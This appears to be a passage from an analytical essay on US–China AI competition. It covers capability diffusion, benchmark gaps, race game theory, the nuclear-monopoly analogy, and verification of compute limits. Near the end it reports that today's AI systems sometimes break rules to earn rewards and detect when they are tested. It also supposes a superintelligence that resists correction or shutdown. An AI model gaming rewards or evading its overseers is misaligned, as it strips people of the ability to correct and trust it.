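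If neither interference nor nuclear weapons stopped the leader, it would still have to make its advantage last. In the example with *b* = 2, the leader becomes eleven times as capable as the follower, but if one time unit is ten years, the follower reaches the same level a year later. If progress then slows near physical limits, the ratio between them shrinks back toward 1. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use that year to stop the follower's progress.

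The United States had such a window after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had few bombs at first and never used them to stop the Soviet program. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A superintelligent system might make less violent methods possible, such as disabling a rival's data centers without killing anyone. But the rival could already have nuclear weapons, and the leader would have to decide within months whether to risk a war for an advantage it might otherwise lose.

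## Fast diffusion and the shrinking value of a lead

The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Leads in AI have been much shorter. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. One reason is diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond those who first had it. Diffusion reduces what a government can gain by being first, which should make racing less attractive. But it also makes catching up cheap, which brings in more competitors and forces the leader to keep spending.

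### How AI capabilities spread

Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for competitors to reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Published papers make this kind of copying easier, as do researchers who change jobs or gossip with friends at other companies.

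Finished models can also spread. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can also run and modify it, without permission. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier, the most capable models available.

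A company can also train its model on a rival model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model.

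A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, partly because reasoning models need extensive trial and error. The leader can also prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself.

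Falling costs then bring each capability within reach of more users. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

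*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a smaller fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of the decline may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of the price. These figures also cover only the cost of running a model. A country that wants to train its own still has to pay for chips and experiments.

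### What spreads more slowly

Copying an idea takes much less time than building a data center. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls on chips are one reason for the gap, though Chinese companies partly get around them by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad.

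In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for such a difference. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The rival can also copy the company's methods, especially if the company's models are open. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

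Skilled people are also hard to recruit quickly. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But researchers who do move take with them the practical knowledge that published papers leave out.

Military applications probably spread slowest, because armed forces have to make AI work reliably in combat. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns against rushing tests, citing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. An army that downloads a rival's model still has to do its own testing, because it will connect the model to different weapons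 and sensors.

Soldiers also need to know how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that fighters learn this in wars and can't learn it from open-source AI. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Cartel members have also reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, although the attacks were already increasing before those reports appeared. So far, human skill has spread rather than AI, and it has spread quickly.

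### How far ahead the United States is

Seven months is the average lag, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been anywhere from four to 14 months behind the American frontier. It also compared open and closed models over a shorter period, January to May 2026, and found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind on average. That gap in capability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

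The measured gap between models depends heavily on who chooses the tests. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. V4 was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included tests the public had never seen.

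V4 scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the public tests.

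Percentages can also be misleading. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A model that scores 96 percent on a test makes four times as many mistakes as one that scores 99, while models that score 50 and 53 are almost equally good.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked very differently on different tasks. In a popular ranking of chat models, it placed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before, and it cost 40 percent less than Opus. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

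British and American government testers then tried K3 on cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

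Even the cyber results are only a rough guide to military power. The simulated network had no defenders, and those on a real network might stop both models or neither. Benchmarks also compare single models, while a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. They usually cover only released models, so they miss any that a company or intelligence agency keeps secret. They also can't show whether an army has connected a model to its weapons or whether its officers trust it.

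If the United States paused, a seven-month lead would probably last longer than seven months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that part of China's progress comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and returning researchers. If half of it does, and that half ended as soon as American progress stopped, China would move at half speed and take 14 months to close the gap. In practice, China could keep copying existing American models for a while, so closing the gap would probably take between seven and 14 months.

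### What a lead is worth

Suppose a new AI capability costs a state 100 units to develop and gives it an advantage worth 10 units a month until its rival catches up. A 24-month lead brings in 240 units, for a profit of 140, but a six-month lead brings in only 60, for a loss of 40. The state breaks even at ten months. If its only aim were to profit from being ahead, it would stop developing such capabilities once it expected its rival to catch up sooner than that.

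But states also fear being behind. Suppose a state loses 20 units for each month it is behind, perhaps because its rival can read its communications. Suppose also that the follower can copy the capability for free when the lead ends, and that if both states race, they get the capability at the same time. The table gives the results for State A, which are the same for its rival.

| Length of lead | Only A races | Only the rival races | Both race | Neither races |
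|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | +140 | −480 | −100 | 0 |
| 6 months | −40 | −120 | −100 | 0 |
| 4 months | −60 | −80 | −100 | 0 |

With a 24-month lead, A should race whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, A gains 140 by racing and nothing by holding back. If the rival races, A loses 100 by racing and 480 by holding back. The rival reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and lose 100 although both would have been better off if neither had started.

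With a six-month lead, A does best by copying whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, A should too, because a lead that short isn't worth racing for. If the rival races, A should race, because it would lose 100 by racing and 120 by holding back. Each state may therefore race because it expects the other to, even though neither wants the lead. On these numbers, A should race if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will.

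With a four-month lead, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Even if the rival races, A loses only 80 by waiting and copying.

So in this example, diffusion changes the incentive to race at two thresholds rather than gradually. Once the lead falls below ten months, mutual restraint becomes possible if the two states trust each other enough, and below five months it is possible without trust. The measured gaps between American and Chinese models fall on both sides of the five-month threshold, but that threshold depends on the example's invented numbers. If each month behind meant a loss of 40 units, A would have to race if its rival did, even for a lead of only three months.

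Diffusion can also lower the cost of the capability in the example. If copied methods and cheaper computing reduce it from 100 to 40, a six-month lead earns a profit of 20, and A should race even if nobody else does. When catching up is cheap, a race is therefore less rewarding for the leader and easier for others to enter.

Fast diffusion also increases the number of rivals that have to hold back. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, and notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its success in early 2025. Suppose each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of racing, and that A loses as much if one rival races as if several do. A can safely hold back against a single rival, but with eleven there is about a 69 percent chance that at least one will race, so A should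 race too.

A leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. If each lead lasts six months and the next one costs another 100, the leader spends 200 a year to gain 120. It loses 80 a year, but falling behind for the whole year would cost it 240, so it continues. Something like this may be happening among companies. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the newest models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older capabilities became cheaper. But companies also have commercial reasons to spend this much, since the best model attracts the most customers.

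### Four years with the only bomb

The Soviet Union used several of the same routes to get the bomb. The explosions over Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved that a bomb would work. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of its bomb project that described in general terms how the project had produced the material for its bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. German scientists worked on the Soviet project after the war.

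Even with so much help, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, and historians usually estimate that spying saved it only a year or two. It had to find uranium, much of it in Eastern Europe, and build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium from it. A bomb design was of little use until those plants were running. A shortage of advanced chips slows China down in a similar way, except that a country with few chips can still run a copied model on a small scale, while a country without plutonium can't build even one plutonium bomb.

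The American nuclear monopoly was also worth less than many people would have guessed in 1945. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. With so few bombs, and only aircraft to deliver them, the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union quickly. By the time the United States had a large arsenal, the Soviet Union had an arsenal of its own.

American intelligence also misjudged how long the lead would last. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, it still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. A government decides whether to race based on the lead it expects, so in the example a state that expects 24 months and gets six will enter a race it would have been better off avoiding. In AI, a state might make this error by trusting private tests on which a rival's models look weak, without knowing what the rival has kept secret.

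The United States kept racing after it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the United States tested its first in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. The American lead was shorter than it had been with the atomic bomb, and each side was now racing because it feared what the other would do with a lead.

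### When a few months are enough

The argument that fast diffusion makes AI competition safer depends on short leads being worth little. That would be false if the leader could disarm its rival or stop the rival's AI program within a few months. Suppose that in the six-month case a state that races alone has a 10 percent chance of winning the competition for good, and that the winner would gain 1,000 units and the loser would lose 1,000. The payoff from racing alone rises from −40 to 60, and the payoff from being the only state not to race falls from −120 to −220. Both states should then race whatever the other does, just as with a 24-month lead. A chance of just over 4 percent would be enough to produce this result.

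A short lead may be more dangerous than a long one. A leader that is two years ahead can wait, negotiate and check whether its plan would work, but if it is only six months ahead, it has to use its advantage soon or lose it. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to act first. By shortening leads, fast diffusion could therefore weaken crisis stability while also reducing the ordinary value of a lead.

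The nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence against this possibility. Four years were not enough, but the United States spent much of that time building up its arsenal, while a government with plenty of chips could run a new model at scale within days. Six months would also matter more if leads compound. A lead of a few months could plausibly decide a single operation, such as a surprise cyberattack, since the best American models did much better than K3 at hacking in July. It seems much less likely to decide a war between nuclear powers, because a large, well-hidden nuclear force is so hard to disarm.

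### When everyone catches up

Fast diffusion could also give dozens of states and many smaller groups capabilities that only a few governments should have. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to release its weights less than two weeks after launch. An attacker who could keep trying at a 10 percent success rate would have about a 90 percent chance of success within 22 attempts if nobody noticed the failures, although somebody probably would on a well-defended network.

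Kempkey and colleagues model the expected harm from terrorism as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage if it does. Diffusion increases the number of attempts even if the other two factors stay the same. If every holder of a dangerous capability has a 1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 3 percent with three holders and about 40 percent with fifty. Falling costs add more holders. If the price of an AI-enabled attack fell 13-fold a year, one that cost $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

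The same models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so the damage from each attack might fall as the number of attempts rises. This works better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, since a company can repair a program for all its users but nobody can do the same for the human body. Practical barriers also help, because someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

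Governments could reduce this danger by keeping the most capable models closed and guarding them against theft. But the measures that keep a model from terrorists also keep it from rival states. In the earlier example, if these measures lengthened the leader's advantage from six months to 24, both states would again have a reason to race whatever the other did.

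## Hidden progress, worst-case planning and verified limits

A government that orders a new weapon has to guess what its rival will have by the time the weapon is ready, and it may not even know what the rival has now. Both kinds of uncertainty lead careful planners to build more than they turn out to need.

### Preparing for the largest possible rival

Suppose a rival has 50 missiles, and analysts think it can build from 20 to 100 more each year. If a new missile takes five years to design and build, a government that orders missiles today has to prepare for a rival with 150 to 550 missiles. If a missile took one year, the range would be 70 to 150.

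Planners usually prepare for the upper part of the range because underestimating the rival is worse than overestimating it. Suppose a government wants to match its rival's force, and being one missile short is nine times as bad as having one too many. It should then keep ordering missiles as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 10 percent. If the rival is equally likely to have any number from 150 to 550, the government should prepare for 510, although the average is 350. So even a government with no aggressive aims will usually build more than it needs. The rival sees the extra missiles but not the reasoning behind them, and its planners do the same calculation.

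The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the best-known example. In October 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had been bluffing, and his boasts helped to create a real American lead.

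The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Fear of a Soviet lead explains why the program began so hurriedly, but not why it continued when the United States was ahead ten to one. Accurate information came too late to stop the buildup, which by then had political support and also served other purposes.

With AI, the range of a rival's possible capabilities can widen much faster because progress compounds. If a rival's capability might grow anywhere from twofold to tenfold a year, in two years it could be anywhere from four to 100 times today's level. A government can repurpose existing chips almost immediately, but building a large data center with its own power supply takes longer. A government that approves one today has to guess where in that range its rival will be when the data center opens.

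### What outsiders can see of AI

Large data centers are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate their capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But outsiders can see much less of what happens inside them.

| | What outsiders can learn | What they usually can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Location, size and power supply | What the chips are computing |
| Chip purchases | Sales by the big manufacturers | Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad |
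| Released models | Prices and test scores | Unpublished training methods |
| Unreleased models | Leaks and company announcements | Their number and abilities |
| Algorithms | Published papers | Improvements that companies keep secret |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI companies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, still expect outsiders to learn of major breakthroughs fairly quickly, because companies profit from selling and publicizing them. This seems right as long as a company earns more by selling its best model than by keeping it. If the model can do most of the company's research, the company may prefer to use it in secret, and the government may prefer this too.

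A government that knew exactly what a rival's model could do might still not know how the rival planned to use it. The same software can plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a civilian cargo ship steered by AI. Someone could fit it with missile launchers, and because it wouldn't need a crew, it would look like any other cargo ship. They think some conversions could take hours instead of months. If a rival has 100,000 advanced chips and uses 10,000 of them for military work, a cautious planner may have to prepare for military use of all 100,000.

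Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She argues that a faster and more open race could make rivals safer by shortening the period in which they have to guess. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, considers speed itself dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because in a fast but secret race each government would have more to find out about the other's progress and less time to do it.

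### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Openness has a cost too. Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model in which two states race to develop a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a fixed research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

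e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 0, luck alone picks the winner. If *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. With a very large *m*, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes the disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

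In the simplest case, performance alone decides the winner and both states know each other's capability. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η) times the leader's level of safety, so it will cut its own safety to that level to win, but no further. The leader has to match the follower's performance. This leaves it with a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by η, or full safety if its lead is larger than η, so a leader that is only slightly ahead can keep almost no safety.

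When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can be more cautious because it is probably ahead. If all capability levels were equally likely beforehand, a state with capability *x* has a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.8, the two cases give very different risks.

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if each knows the other's | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own |
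|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0% | 50% |

In a decisive race, learning a rival's position therefore raises the risk if the rival is close and lowers it if the rival is far away. When luck matters more, cutting safety does less for a state's chance of winning, even against a close rival. Open information is then safer than secrecy, averaged over all possible pairs of rivals. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

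They also find that states do at least as well on safety if they don't even know their own capability. Such a state can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. Governments are unlikely to stay that ignorant for long, but this may describe the early stages of some technologies. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the time.

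Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first satellite as an example of a close race becoming public. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the American satellite program little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because it kept them secret.

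The model leaves out much of what matters for arms race stability. Its states can't buy more chips in response to bad news or choose to stay out of the race. It also omits how secrets are discovered. If South Africa's neighbors had discovered the weapons during a crisis, secrecy might have looked like a much worse policy.

Still, the result counts against trying to calm the AI race by publishing test scores. The best American and Chinese models are fairly close, and if more spending on research reliably produces better models, the race is probably quite decisive. A public test that showed the two countries exactly level might then lead both to do less safety work. Openness would be more likely to help if it came with a limit on what either side could do next.

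### Inspections that reveal too much

An agreed limit can replace a planner's guess with a known number, but only if each side can check that the other is complying. Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, argued in 2020 that the difficulty of checking this safely is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring that is strong enough to assure one side that the other isn't cheating may also show an enemy where to attack or what to copy. A limit is possible only if some level of monitoring can provide that assurance without revealing too much, and for many weapons no such level exists.

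Nuclear power plants are a favorable case for verification because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, an inspector in a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Governments could therefore accept fairly intrusive visits. But to confirm that a data center isn't training a forbidden model, an inspector may have to examine its code and training data. That would risk exposing the methods that keep the leader in AI ahead, or how far behind the follower is. Either country might also reveal flaws that the other could use to break into its systems.

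For this reason Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are too similar to tell apart and too widespread to inspect safely. They want governments to make the military uses of AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must run on separate hardware or carry technical markers that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

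In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and satellite launch rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the civilian rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These differences made missiles easy to tell from space rockets, although nobody had introduced them to help arms control.

Governments, though, put missiles in silos for good military reasons and gain nothing by making them look like civilian rockets. A marker on military AI would have no military use to its owner, so a government that wanted to cheat could leave it off. The proposal also does little about the fear that drives much of the AI race, that a rival will build a superintelligent system in a civilian laboratory and later find military uses for it.

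### Catching a breakout in time

No inspector can guarantee that a state will never cheat, so the other side needs enough warning to respond. Cheating becomes unattractive if detection time plus response time is shorter than breakout time, the time the cheater needs to get from the agreed limit to a useful advantage.

If a breakout takes four months and the other side needs two months to detect it and three to respond, the response comes a month too late. If better monitoring cuts detection time to half a month, the response comes half a month before the cheater gains its advantage.

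If AI made research twice as fast, the same breakout would take only two months. Even instant detection would then be too late, because responding takes three months. The other side could prepare its response in advance, for instance by keeping spare data centers ready to run. But a government with idle data centers could use them for a breakout of its own, so each side's precautions would shorten the time available to the other.

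Setting the limit lower avoids this. If both sides stopped at a level from which a breakout took eight months instead of four, a rival that needed two months to detect it and three to respond could still act in time. A stricter limit can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, which is useful if strong monitoring would expose secrets. It also requires each side to give up more capability, and rivals to agree before either gets close to the level that worries them.

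The calculation assumes that governments act on what they find. After an ambiguous report from inspectors, a president may spend weeks deciding whether it is correct and what to do about it, and the response time should include those weeks.

### How better algorithms erode a limit on computing power

Many proposals would limit the computing power that a country or company can use to train a model, because chips are easier to count than ideas. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold in the earlier estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used.

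A training run would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in three months on about 32,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. The table shows how many of these chips would train an equally capable model in three months at later dates.

| Years later | Chips needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Chips needed if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
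| 1 | 5,300 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 890 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,200 |

A satellite could easily spot the first data center, but 150 chips could fit in an ordinary office building. A developer that stayed just under the limit could also use the more efficient methods to train better models every year. To hold capability at today's level with sixfold progress, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 5 × 10²³ operations within three years, which would bring thousands of ordinary computing projects under inspection.

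A limit of this size may already be too high. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the world's most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capability. In a forum discussion the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large data centers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covered most of the Claude models, not all, so the largest ones may have used more.

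These findings weaken the case for limits on single training runs more than the case for limits on a country's total computing power. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The sixfold estimate also comes from a period when companies had more chips for experiments each year. A limit that covered experiments as well as final training runs would probably slow efficiency growth, though nobody knows by how much.

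Another approach is to limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

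Better algorithms reduce the loss just as more chips do, so algorithmic progress wouldn't make this limit obsolete in the same way. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its models much more capable. Only the developer or someone else with access to the model can measure its loss, so the measure doesn't help with a model that a government is hiding.

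### Checking without seeing everything

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way around Coe and Vaynman's problem. They would add a small security processor to every advanced AI chip. The processor could confirm facts about what the chip had done, such as whether a training run had stayed under a limit, or refuse to run programs that broke agreed rules. If it worked, an inspector wouldn't have to see the code or the training data.

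Each country would first have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a way to control or fool the processor. This worry is reasonable, since many people suspect the US National Security Agency of having secretly weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly and making each side justify every choice. If the two sides distrusted each other too much for that, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and lock itself whenever the processors disagreed. They think the extra hardware might then add 10 percent to the cost instead of 5.

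International staff would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheater slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000, so an attempt to equip a large data center this way would almost certainly fail. But stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device, and the chance of catching it is 0.1 percent.

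The bigger gap is chips that never pass through the system, because a country either makes them in secret or bought them before the agreement. Aarne and Petrie would register existing stocks and rely partly on intelligence agencies to find the rest. They expect small unregistered stocks to matter little, since these couldn't produce the most powerful models. With sixfold efficiency gains, however, a small stock could produce models that match today's best within a few years. They think governments could introduce a basic version of the scheme fairly quickly, but would need much longer to reach a high level of assurance and longer still to replace the chips already in use.

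Other proposals rely on records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log everything they do with their chips and publish the totals. In one example, a company normally spends 66 percent of its computing power on making its models more capable. During a slowdown, it would reduce this to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers. The company would keep its chips and much of its income, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a ban on new data centers.

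Companies could falsify the logs, and Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, one limited to 20 percent could use 26 percent, almost a third more than allowed.

The same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, so a company could quickly end its restraint. Its competitors could respond just as quickly if they found out, which makes fast detection the most important part of the scheme.

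Auditors would also need to know which work counts toward a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, warn that companies will relabel projects to escape it. They reject the safest rule, counting everything an AI company does, because it would also restrict safety research and outside access to the models. But they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that makes AI more capable.

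Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI systems. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. This kind of access could work reasonably well among American companies, which share a legal system. It is much harder to imagine Chinese auditors working inside Anthropic, or American auditors inside Huawei, so an agreement between the two governments would probably have to rely more on the chips themselves.

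### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI but have not agreed to limit it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026 and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move from "opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

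Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea later that week, during Xi's state visit. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use that term. The Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers only to artificial intelligence.

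On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

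An alert channel could help in a crisis. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But the alert would also reveal that the system was capable of the break-in, so each government has a reason to stay silent about the incidents that matter most. Sharing test methods could be more useful for a later agreement, because two governments can't limit what a model can do until they agree on how to measure it.

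## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the incentive to race

In the Cold War, a new missile cost money and could frighten the other side, but it stayed in its silo unless someone launched it. A superintelligent AI system might act without orders. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behavior they want, but they can't reliably check what goals a system has learned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that today's systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn their rewards, and can often tell when someone is testing them. If a far more capable system had goals that conflicted with people's, its developers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The country that won the race could then suffer as much as the loser and the rest of the world.

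The first atomic test raised a similar worry, because some physicists thought it might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recall that one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. The physicists could at least calculate that such a disaster was very unlikely. Nobody can make that calculation for superintelligence, and expert opinion varies widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

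### A game with two thresholds

Suppose two states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it loses control with probability *p*, and both get −100. Otherwise, it gets 100 and its rival gets 0. If both race, they hurry more, so the probability that both get −100 rises to *p* + 0.1. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average.

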